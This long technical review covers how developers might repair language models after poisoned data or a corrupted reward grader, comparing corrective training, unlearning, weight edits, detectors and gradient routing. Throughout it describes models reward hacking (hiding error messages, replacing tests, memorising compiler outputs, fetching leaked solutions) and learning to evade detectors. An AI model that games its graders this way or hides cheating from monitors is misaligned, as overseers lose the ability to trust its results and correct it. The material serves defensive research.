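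Askin and colleagues tested how closely corrective data has to match the data that caused the misalignment. They divided their data into 12 cells by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They misaligned a model with bad answers from one cell, retrained it on good answers from one cell, and tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. The misalignment was usually worst on prompts with the same task as the bad answers. The repair depended much less on the task, and good answers from most cells brought the average rate of misalignment close to zero whichever task the bad answers came from.

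A developer who knows only roughly what the model learned from the poison could therefore restore its general behavior. However, an average over 240 varied prompts can be close to zero even if the model still behaves badly in one narrow context.

Askin and colleagues also repaired models with the help of an aligned teacher model. One version used the method by which they had passed on misalignment, with the teacher only scoring the tokens. Training minimises

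E[Σ (log π_s(x_i) − log π_T(x_i))]

over the affected model's own answers, where x_i is a token, π_s is the probability the affected model gave it, and π_T is the teacher's. This discourages tokens that the affected model favours more than the teacher does. It brought misalignment close to the level of the original model, as did training on answers that the teacher had written.

In the example run, the checkpoint from step 7,000 would be a natural teacher because it never learned from the altered grader, and the developer wouldn't have to write any good examples. But it also lacks whatever the model learned in the next 2,000 steps, so using it as the teacher would probably weaken those skills too. The developer might limit the damage by using it only on coding tasks. The method also cannot correct an exploit that never appears in the affected model's answers.

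Aligned teachers repaired models more completely than misaligned teachers had corrupted them. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment. If so, repair would probably work less well on a model that was poisoned before its safety training.

### Misbehaviour that remains in familiar contexts

Dubiński and colleagues tested a repaired model on ordinary questions and on questions designed to resemble the poisoned training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, as Wang and colleagues had done, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and scored about normal on a truthfulness test. When a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, roughly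 ten times the rate without the template. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt before any of this training.

The ratio sounds worse than the rate of 0.41%, which is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, each asked 100 times in each of three training runs). Those answers were concentrated in two of the questions. The original study of emergent misalignment found a rate of 65% when prompts resembled the insecure code. The two tests may not be strictly comparable, but the repair seems to have removed most of the misbehaviour even on such prompts. It also did far better than dilution. In the mixing experiment described earlier, the rate with the Python template was 22.3% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

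They explain the residue by distinguishing two things the model learns from bad data, a general shift in behavior and habits tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template. Ordinary chat counteracts the general shift but contains no code templates, so it does little to change how the model responds to them. The score updates described earlier lead to the same conclusion, since they act directly only in the contexts that the good examples cover.

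Corrective training left much more misalignment in models that had acquired it through reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that became misaligned by learning to cheat in coding environments. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. This is closer to the developer's problem than the fine-tuning experiments, because the models learned the bad behaviour as agents and the repair used chat-like prompts. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that deliberately planted backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

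The corrective examples should therefore look as much like the poisoned environment as possible, with the same system prompt, tools and file layout, but with honest work in place of the exploit. Epifano found no such advantage from reusing the poisoned questions, but he tested only on general questions, and any benefit would more likely show up on prompts that resemble the poison.

If an attacker planted a trigger that the developer does not know about, matching the environment's format may not help, because neither the good examples nor the repaired environment will contain the trigger.

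### When the good answers are longer

Some quick repairs may work partly because of superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad, then good, then bad advice, or on good, then bad, then good. The repair looked fast at first. About 40 safe examples cut misalignment sharply, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back.

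The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice worked again. The model still recovered with matched answers, so length does not fully explain the recovery. The team tested one base model on eight questions and did not explain how length produced the effect. Perhaps the model first learned to write longer answers, and the judging model rated those less objectionable.

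Length is unlikely to explain Epifano's results. He told the model that wrote his corrections to stay within 25% of the original length, and he chose chat examples with a similar spread of lengths. Wang and colleagues' repair with health advice is harder to interpret, because health advice and insecure code differ in subject, format and style.

The relapse that Rao and colleagues observed does not show that any of the original misalignment survived the repair, because the same bad advice also misaligns a model that has never been trained on it. Showing that some survived would require a comparison in which the repaired model became misaligned faster than a clean one.

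### Patching environments during a run

Developers of large models often fix an environment mid-run and keep training the same weights, which amounts to corrective reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a run in which a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini found two exploits that affected nearly all its training environments. Engineers patched the bugs behind each exploit, and the rate of cheating fell sharply both times.

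How much a drop in the exploit rate shows about the model depends on the patch. If the developer restores a grader, the model can still hide an error message but earns no reward for it. The developer can then count the attempts, and training can discourage them whenever an honest fix appears in the same group. If the developer instead locks the files that the exploit needs, the measured rate drops to zero immediately, even if the model would still use the exploit wherever it could. Training then has no successful attempts to discourage. OpenAI's account does not separate these effects. Doing so would require testing the later model in an environment where the exploits still worked.

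Zarov and colleagues also patched environments throughout their run, and the exploits that replaced the old ones could earn high rewards. After they removed leaked solutions from one coding environment, attempts that fetched a solution over the network earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. That gap would have strongly reinforced the new exploit if the team had not found it.

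In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. The environment already renamed identifiers and changed the spacing before grading to prevent this, but the agent had built the table to ignore such changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Changing the programs more deeply made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues advise developers to fix the underlying property that allows an exploit rather than its symptom, and they think only new programs for every build would solve the problem completely.

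The model may have learned a general habit of looking for ready-made answers and applied it wherever it could. Or it may have discovered each exploit separately, because cheating was still the easiest way to earn a reward. The audits do not show which happened. In both cases, a drop in the use of one exploit is weak evidence of how the model would behave in an environment with a different flaw.

A patch can block honest work, as Zarov and colleagues found with some of their new checks. During corrective training, an honest fix that the grader wrongly rejects gets the same score of zero as hiding an error message, so training doesn't favor the honest fix. A patched grader can also still give too much credit. In an environment where agents had to write a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended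 at exactly that score. Before resuming training, the developer can run known honest solutions through the repaired grader to check that they pass, and run programs that do nothing or always give the same answer to check that they score close to zero.

Xiaomi combined repaired environments with supervised examples. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that in early experiments the model tended to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by installing a newer version of the software it was meant to fix and copying the solution. Xiaomi collected such cases and had the model reflect on the faulty reasoning, revise that turn, and continue the task properly. The revised reasoning kept the original mistake recognisable and explicitly corrected it. Xiaomi added these examples to training before the reinforcement learning stage and found that they improved the model's alignment, but it gives no figures for their separate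 effect.

Revised rollouts could fill a gap in ordinary corrective data because they start where the model has already begun to cheat. A set of clean solutions never shows it what to do from there. The developer in the running example could take rollouts from step 9,000, find the point in each where the model is about to hide an error message, and have a trusted model or a person rewrite the rest.

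Xiaomi also cleaned up its environments and had a separate agent search them for exploits until it could find no more. During the final run, a grading model gave zero reward to attempts it confirmed as cheating. The logged share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been several hundred confirmed cases per step. The low rate is also not evidence that the corrective examples worked, because the clean-up had removed most of the known opportunities to cheat.

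Training environments will usually still contain flaws that nobody has found, and inoculation prompting is meant to limit what the model learns from them. Developers tell the model during training that using the exploit is acceptable, so that learning the exploit does not also teach it to see itself as a cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was present, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Inoculation prompting may make further training in imperfect environments safer, but it does not undo what the model has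 already learned.

### Using a detector as the training signal

A developer who cannot restore a reliable grader might instead use a detector and train the model with a penalty for every attempt it flags. The detector could be a language model that reads each attempt, or a classifier that reads the affected model's internal activations. But the affected model might learn to evade the detector.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an undetected exploit earns a reward R, a flagged one earns −c, and the detector flags a share d of attempts that use a particular version of the exploit. The average reward for that version is

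(1 − d)R − dc = R − d(R + c)

Suppose the detector flags an obvious version 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time. If R is 1 and c is 0, they earn 0.1 and 0.9 on average. If c is 1, they earn −0.8 and 0.8. The heavier penalty makes the obvious version much less attractive, but it also doubles the gap between the two, from 0.8 to 1.6. The subtle version still earns almost as much as an honest fix.

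Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three environments with known loopholes. They found that penalising detected cheating can teach the model to evade the detector. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but created more pressure to evade. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work, because the model changed its behaviour in response. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

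A detector is much safer as an addition to a repaired grader than as a replacement for one. If the repaired grader gives no reward for the exploit, R is 0, and even a version the detector never flags earns no more than an honest failure, so the model has little to gain from evading the detector. This only works if the grader rejects every version of the exploit, including those the detector misses.

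Once the developer has trained the model against a detector, that detector's readings are no longer good evidence that the repair worked. A drop in flagged attempts could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides the cheating better. A second detector only partly solves this, because Wong and colleagues found that evasion learned against one language model judge could also lower the accuracy of others. Leaving flagged attempts out of training may work better than penalising them. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this put less pressure on the model to evade detection, although it did not always stop the cheating.

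Wong and colleagues describe monitoring as no substitute for careful environment design, and one of their most useful results doesn't depend on a detector. On a set of hard coding problems, every unmonitored run learned to cheat. When they added enough easier problems that the model could solve about half the set before training, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell to 60%. A developer who continues reinforcement learning after restoring the grader could therefore start with bugs the model can often fix honestly and add harder ones as honest fixes become more common.

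## Unlearning and direct edits to the weights

Unlearning starts from the bad examples and tries to reverse what the model learned from them, whereas corrective training gives the model better behaviour to imitate. Ideally, the developer would take the weights from step 9,000, remove the effect of the altered grader, and keep the rest of the training, using far less than the 20 or 85 units that a rollback needs. Researchers built most unlearning methods to delete private or copyrighted data, and have tested them mainly on image classifiers and on language models trained on fixed datasets.

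### Training in reverse on the bad examples

The most direct method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, ℓ = −log π_θ(y | x), where x is the task and y is the answer. Gradient ascent takes the bad answers and raises it:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ

Here η is the learning rate. Each step lowers the score of every token in the bad answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. These updates grow as training makes the token less likely, unlike updates from good examples, which shrink as training proceeds. The loss also has no upper limit, so training for too long wrecks the model. Like GRPO, gradient ascent penalizes the sensible steps in a bad rollout along with the dishonest ones.

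A common remedy is to train on ordinary examples at the same time, minimising

c · (loss on ordinary examples) − (1 − c) · (loss on bad examples)

where c sets the balance. This helps to preserve the model's other abilities, but the second term still has no limit.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does have one. It keeps the part of DPO that concerns the rejected answer and drops the part that concerns the preferred one. For each bad answer, it minimises

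(2/β) log(1 + r^β), with r = π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the model before unlearning and β is a constant. The resulting step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If β is 1, this factor starts at 1, falls to 0.18 once the bad answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore slows down as it succeeds, which protects the model but can leave some of the behaviour in place.

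Neither gradient ascent nor NPO trains the model toward a correct answer. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, compared several methods on RESTOR, a benchmark that some of the same researchers had created to measure whether unlearning restores lost knowledge. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false statements about well-known subjects, which lowered its accuracy on 1,051 questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. NPO raised accuracy only to 48.5%, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary text lowered it further, to 26.1%. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, both methods left accuracy below the corrupted model's 37.6%. Making a false answer less likely makes the alternatives more likely, and most of them are also wrong.

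### Shrinking the weights that the poison uses

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It looks for weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the training data as a whole, and moves them towards zero. The importance F_i of weight i is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which the developer computes once on the bad examples and once on all the data. SSD then applies the rule

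θ_i ← θ_i · min(λF_i(all)/F_i(bad), 1) if F_i(bad) > αF_i(all)

and leaves every other weight alone. The threshold α decides which weights to shrink, and λ decides by how much. If α is 10 and λ is 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the bad examples shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, while a weight that is five times as important stays the same.

In Goel and colleagues' tests, SSD was the method that worked when given a tenth of the poisoned images. It needs only enough of them to locate the right weights, but its settings are hard to choose. Accuracy on the remaining training data, the natural check for damage, is misleading because that data still contains unidentified poisoned images. When the repair works, the model starts to give those images their true labels instead of the attacker's, so the measured accuracy falls even though the model has improved.

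*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) deals with this by using the known poisoned images instead to decide when to stop. Its search starts with very light dampening and makes it about 10% more aggressive each round, until the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on those images drops below 20% of its original level. The threshold is above zero because some poisoned images really do belong to the attacker's chosen class, and making the model get those wrong would require damaging it.

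Potion also estimates importance differently, as

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ |∂‖f(x_k)‖ / ∂θ_i|

where f(x_k) is the model's output on example k and N is the number of examples. An earlier variant of SSD squared the length of the output before taking the derivative, which produced more extreme values. If the estimate wrongly puts a weight's importance to ordinary data near zero, the weight looks as if it serves only the poison, and the method shrinks something the model needs. Leaving out the square makes this error less common.

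Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on Goel and colleagues' white-patch backdoor. They used two small image classifiers, poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and varied the share of the poisoned images identified to Potion from 10% to 100%. Their main measure was how often the repaired model gave patched images their true label, as a percentage of the rate for a model retrained without any poison.

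| Response | Healed, average over all shares | Accuracy change | Healed, all poison known | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 94.50% | −1.19 |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 85.89% | −4.07 |
| Retraining | 40.68% | +0.04 | 99.99% | +0.19 |
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |

The accuracy changes are in percentage points, on images without the patch. SSD sometimes lost up to 20 points, which the averages don't show. Potion took about 11 seconds on the smaller classifier, compared with 141 for retraining. Given a single poisoned image, it still healed 68%, and accuracy fell by 1.34 points.

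Other attacks were harder to repair. Schoepf and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image classifier (a vision transformer) on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Potion healed 97% of the images when the trigger was a white patch, but 81% when it was a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it healed 71% with the patch and 68% with the wave. Retraining on the incompletely cleaned data healed 65% with the wave, so Potion's advantage had shrunk to three percentage points.

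### Tests with every poisoned example identified

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a complete list of the poisoned examples. The methods included gradient ascent, SSD, further training on the clean data with or without added noise, and resetting and retraining the last three layers. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. The team also tried smaller budgets, down to 2% for one of the attacks.

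The tests used two small models, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that judged whether film reviews were positive. In most tests, the poison made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. One attack made the image classifier mislabel a particular picture, and another lowered its overall accuracy. A third taught GPT-2 to misjudge reviews containing the word "Disney".

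The fourth attack was harmless, and its only purpose was to reveal whether any trace of the poison remained. Before training, the team added random Gaussian noise ξ to some of the inputs and kept a record of it. To examine a model afterwards, they took the clean version of each input, calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to that input, and computed

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model owes nothing to the noise, g and ξ are independent, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the noisy input leaves a slight correlation, which shifts the mean.

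In one test with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 from zero afterwards, so the method had removed about a third of the trace. Chance alone would rarely move an average of 750 values by more than 0.07. But the trace is faint in any single image. An auditor who accepted a false alarm rate of 1% would recognise about 2.4% of the noisy images before unlearning and 1.8% afterwards. The measure is valuable because it needs only one trained model and detects residue that a standard test missed, but it reveals little about how the model behaves. A developer can use it only on noise planted before training, not on an attacker's poison.

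None of the eight methods dealt with all four attacks as well as retraining did. Gradient ascent removed some of the noise and the targeted mislabelling from the image classifier, but accuracy fell by well over 10 points each time. Against the attack on general accuracy, it left the classifier no better than chance. Further training on clean data with added noise gave the best result on the noisy images without much loss of accuracy, but on film reviews it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about 10%. SSD failed on the image classifier at every setting the team tried.

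Continuing to train on the clean data gave the best result. Ten more passes through the clean images raised the most heavily poisoned classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. Although the model then performed well on ordinary images, the extra training usually did not remove the targeted mislabelling or the noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. In a simple classifier built on the image model's features, removing the poison required a much larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a small compute budget may run out too soon. The change may also lie in a direction that clean data cannot reach. For linear regression, this follows from the gradient. With weights w, the squared error on an example (x, y) has the gradient

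2(w · x − y)x

which always points along the input x. However long the training continues, clean examples can move w only in directions made up of clean inputs. If the poison has pushed w in a direction that no clean input contains, that part of the push stays. A large language model is not linear, but the argument matches the experience with corrective training, which does little about a trigger that never appears in the good examples.

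### Partly and fully identified poison

Potion easily beats retraining on average, but its results mostly agree with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues once the cases with complete identification are considered separately. When all the poison was identified, both teams found retraining to be better. Across the nine cases with partial identification, the table's averages imply that retraining healed only about 34%, while Potion stayed near 94%.

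Retraining fails in those cases because the model relearns the backdoor from the missed images, as Goel and colleagues found. Dampening depends instead on whether the known images are enough to locate the backdoor in the weights, and a few patched images identify much the same weights as all of them. This advantage should shrink when the poisoned examples have less in common, which is why Schoepf and colleagues did not test swapped labels.

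SSD failed in the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues even when all the poisoned data had been identified. They attribute the difference from earlier results to their more adversarial attacks. A network can handle a visible patch with a few separate weights. The targeted attack used small changes to images, chosen by an algorithm so that training on them would push the model towards one particular mistake. The weights behind that mistake probably also contribute to correct outputs, so shrinking them either damages the model or does too little to remove the mistake.

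Retraining does best when the developer can identify the bad environment, as a version log allows in the case of the altered grader. Dampening would be more attractive if the developer had found a few dozen dishonest rollouts but could not trace where the model learned to produce them. But its favourable results come only from image classifiers with fairly simple triggers. The weights a model uses to hide an error message may overlap heavily with those it uses to read code and edit files. Healing 94% of patched images is also too low a standard for a backdoor, since Schoepf and colleagues warn that any dangerous trigger left in a model could cause serious damage.

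### Subtracting the poison's effect with a saved checkpoint

A clean checkpoint can help even if the developer does not want to return to it. Rezaei and colleagues use it to estimate what the poison did to the weights. They take an old checkpoint with weights θ₀, fine-tune it on the bad data alone to get θ₁, and subtract the change from the present weights θ:

θ_repaired = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The constant α controls how much to subtract. If similar good data is available, the method, called Model State Arithmetic (MSA), also adds back β(θ₂ − θ₀), where θ₂ is the result of continuing training from θ₀ on a sample of that data. MSA needs only as much compute as training on the bad data and a good sample of about the same size.

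The old checkpoint matters because it has not yet learned the bad data. The present model has already learned most of it, so fine-tuning that model on the same data would give a less accurate estimate of the change the data caused. In RESTOR, subtracting a change estimated from the present model left the Llama model at 44.5%, almost where it started. MSA, which uses the old checkpoint, raised it to 63.95%, close to the clean model's 64.8%.

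The test's design partly explains that near-perfect recovery. Rezaei and colleagues had created the corrupted model by fine-tuning the same checkpoint that MSA then used. Repeating that training and subtracting the change should roughly return the checkpoint, which a developer who had it could simply load. The results with older checkpoints are more informative. When they used the Llama model from before its instruction training, accuracy reached 59.4%. For OLMo, whose clean accuracy was 49.8%, a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier gave 45.7%, compared with 47.8% for the latest clean checkpoint.

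Another benchmark, TOFU, tests whether a model can forget some facts and keep similar ones. Rezaei and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove 20 of them. They compared the results with a clean model trained only on the other 180, and had GPT-4o judge which of several candidate answers each reply most resembled. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the older of the two checkpoints for MSA:

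| Method | No longer gives the removed facts | Matches the clean model's answer | Keeps the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 82% | 45% | 92% |
| NPO | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| RMU | 86% | 12% | 99% |

RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, and the repaired model often refuses to answer questions about it. RMU looks best if the only aim is to remove the facts and keep the rest. But a clean model would not refuse, so a refusal can reveal what the developer removed. MSA comes closest to the clean model, though it matches fewer than half of its answers. Matching them is hard because the clean model was not trained on any material about the 20 authors, so its answers about them are made up.

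Some details make the results less encouraging for a developer. The team chose α and β partly by comparing the repaired model with the clean one, which a real developer would not have. Very old checkpoints also did more damage. On TOFU, OLMo kept 82% of the other authors' facts when MSA used the latest clean checkpoint, but 64% when it used one from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. The team also tested bad data followed by more training, as when someone discovers a poison late. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about the authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. MSA still worked about as well with a checkpoint from before the model learned those facts, but with one from afterwards it was worse at both forgetting them and matching the clean model.

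To use the idea against the altered grader, the developer could load the weights from step 7,000 and train them briefly on the coding tasks in two separate runs, one with the altered grader and one with the restored grader. The repair would then be

θ_9000 − α(θ_altered − θ_restored)

Both runs would teach the model to write code, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the exploit. This would take much less compute than repeating 2,000 steps in every environment. However, the method is only an extrapolation from supervised training, and it is harder to apply with reinforcement learning. The model from step 7,000 might not discover the exploit in a short run, and two short runs differ by chance. Fine-tuning on recorded rollouts that hide the error message, and on honest fixes for the same bugs, would probably give a steadier estimate.

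### Making an agent forget an environment

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to make an agent trained by reinforcement learning forget a whole environment. Their main concern was privacy, for example when someone withdraws permission to use a map of their home. Their agents were far smaller and simpler than language models. Most moved through grids, simulated homes or mazes, and learned a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward for taking action a in state s.

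In their first procedure, the agent wanders through the unwanted environment at random to collect experience. Fine-tuning then minimises

E_bad[max_a |Q_new(s, a)|] + E_other[max_a |Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)|]

The first term flattens the agent's predictions in the unwanted environment so that it no longer prefers good actions there. The second keeps its predictions the same in the other environments. Computing the second term for every state would take too long, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from a sample of states in those environments.

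The second procedure changes the unwanted environment and lets the agent learn the wrong lessons there:

1. Change how the environment responds to actions, for instance by adding false obstacles.
2. Train the agent in the changed environment.
3. Score the change by how far it altered the agent's behaviour there and how much reward the agent still earns elsewhere.
4. Use the score to choose the next change, and repeat.

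Ye and colleagues consider an environment forgotten if the agent performs badly in it, and both procedures met that definition. In the grid world, the first procedure increased the average number of steps to the goal from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5. Performance in most of the other environments hardly changed. The second procedure preserved that performance somewhat better, probably because the first also weakened skills that the environments shared.

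This definition conflicts with the goal of recovering a clean model. When Ye and colleagues retrained an agent from scratch without the unwanted environment, it performed almost as well in that environment as the original agent had, because it had learned to avoid obstacles and find targets in the other environments. They therefore counted retraining as a failure, though the same outcome would be a success for a developer with a poisoned environment.

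An agent can also forget an environment without losing a bad habit it learned there. Applied to the poisoned coding environment, either procedure would make the model worse at fixing bugs, the skill the developer included the environment to teach. The model might also keep hiding error messages in other projects, because the second term of the loss, like the scoring in the second procedure, rewards it for performing as before everywhere else. A clean model trained with the restored grader would perform well and honestly in the coding environment.

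### Acting on an internal representation

A developer who doesn't know which weights hold the exploit may still be able to find an activation pattern that accompanies it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for such a pattern in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on coding problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. The models first tried to cheat but failed, because their solutions could not pass the tests they had written. They then tried honest solutions for a while, but could solve few of the problems, so they eventually went back to cheating and replaced the tests with code that always passed.

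Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They subtracted the model's activations for one sentence in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences over 60 pairs to get a direction d. A rollout's score is the projection of its activations h onto that direction, s = h · d. A randomly chosen cheating rollout had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-cheating one. Directions for unrelated properties such as formality did little better than chance.

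The simplest way to use the direction is to remove it while the model writes:

h ← h − max(h · d, 0)d

with d scaled to length 1. A developer could apply this to the model from step 9,000 immediately, without any training. But the weights stay the same, so the exploit can return as soon as someone turns the filter off.

Wu and Tang's main method uses the score during training. They standardise the scores within each group of rollouts on the same task, which gives each rollout a value z, and reduce its reward before calculating the advantages:

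r′ = r − α max(z, 0)

They set α to 2, and report that this suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the direction while the model wrote.

The effect depends heavily on how common the exploit is. Suppose that one of eight rollouts hides the error message, the other seven fail honestly, and the scores separate them perfectly. The exploit's z is then √7, or 2.65, which reduces its reward from 1 to about −4.3 and changes its advantage from +2.65 to −2.65. If seven of the eight hide the message, their z is only 0.38. The altered grader's reward of 1 falls to 0.24, which is still higher than the 0 for an honest failure, so training continues to favour the exploit. If all eight hide it, there is no penalty. The method can stop a rare exploit from becoming common, but on its own it is a weak repair for a model that already cheats most of the time.

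The penalty would probably work better with a restored grader. In the group with seven dishonest rollouts, the exploit's reward would then be 0 before the penalty and −0.76 after it, while the honest failure would stay at 0 and receive an advantage of +2.65. The restored grader alone would give both the same reward. However, the penalty makes an internal detector part of the reward, and the model may learn to cheat without activating the direction. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly moved during reinforcement learning, but they checked this on models trained without the penalty.

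### Building in a removable part before training

Gradient routing avoids having to search for the bad behaviour afterwards by deciding in advance where the model will store it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, developed a version for language models called GRAFT, which works as follows:

1. Freeze the existing weights and add two small sets of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
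2. Generate rollouts with both adapters switched on, and have a monitor flag those that appear to cheat.
3. Update both adapters on the unflagged rollouts, but only the forget adapter, at double strength, on the flagged ones.
4. At the same time, train the model with only the retain adapter switched on, in an environment that offers no way to cheat.
5. Delete the forget adapter before releasing the model.

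The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. Flagged rollouts also do not count towards the average that the other rollouts must beat. If three of eight rollouts fix a bug, four fail and a flagged one hides the message, the average is 3/7 rather than 4/8.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which Khalifa and Khan had seen cheating increase. Their monitor detected only the crudest exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised flagged rollouts, the model stopped using that exploit but learned to delete one of the puzzle's rules from the test, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and almost never after the team deleted the forget adapter. Its success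 rate on a version of the puzzle with no way to cheat was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training, as good as the best alternative they tried. When they updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, the model cheated about 22% of the time, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

Surprisingly, the exploits the monitor could not detect did not spread either. Perhaps the forget adapter gave the whole model such an easy way to cheat during training that it had little to gain from finding another. Ward and colleagues found the same in six toy environments with a much smaller model, although there they also had to penalise flagged cheating when only the retain adapter was on. In a supervised test, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding agents' records that included cheating. With the forget adapter removed, the model never cheated, even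 under prompts meant to encourage it, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

GRAFT could not help the developer who discovers the altered grader at step 9,000 of an ordinary run, because the exploit has already spread through the weights. Deleting the adapter also would not remove a poison that entered the frozen weights before the adapter was added. The experiments tested accidental flaws that the monitor could at least partly detect, but an attacker might choose an exploit that it never flags.

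A developer planning a new run could instead route by source, flagging every rollout from an environment that outsiders supplied. If the environment turned out to be poisoned, deleting the forget adapter might remove much of what the model had learned there without a rollback. It would probably also remove useful skills learned there, so the developer would need to test the model with and without the adapter before relying on the deletion. Ward and colleagues did not test this use.

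## Testing whether a repair removed the behaviour

Corrective training, unlearning and weight edits all leave a model built on poisoned weights, and a low rate of misbehaviour on one set of tests doesn't show how much of the poison remains. More informative tests take more compute. Running the model on ordinary tasks takes little, while a proper comparison with clean reruns can take many times as much as the rollback that the repair was supposed to avoid. Developers will usually start with the tests that take the least compute, so they need to know what a good result on each one rules out.

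### Ordinary behavioural tests

Suppose the developer gives the repaired model n coding tasks and finds no patch that hides the error message. If the model hides the message with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a repaired model hides no error messages in 300 test tasks, it could still be hiding them in 1% of tasks. After 3,000 tasks with none hidden, the true rate could still be 0.1%, which is about 1,000 hidden error messages a day for a coding product that handles a million tasks a day.

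The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once.

| True rate of the behaviour | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.41% | 730 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dubiński and colleagues' repaired GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when a prompt asked for a Python template. Nearly all of those answers came from two of the eight questions, so the rate was about 1.6% on those two and close to zero on the rest. A tester who spread 730 trials evenly over the eight questions would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, but one who picked a single question at random and asked it 730 times would have had only about a 25% chance. Adding tasks is therefore more useful than repeating the same one.

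The count also depends on who or what judges the attempts. If a judge recognises only a share s of the bad ones, the bound rises to 3/(sn). In its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported testing part of its training monitor. The monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, or one that completed only the part of a task that would be graded.

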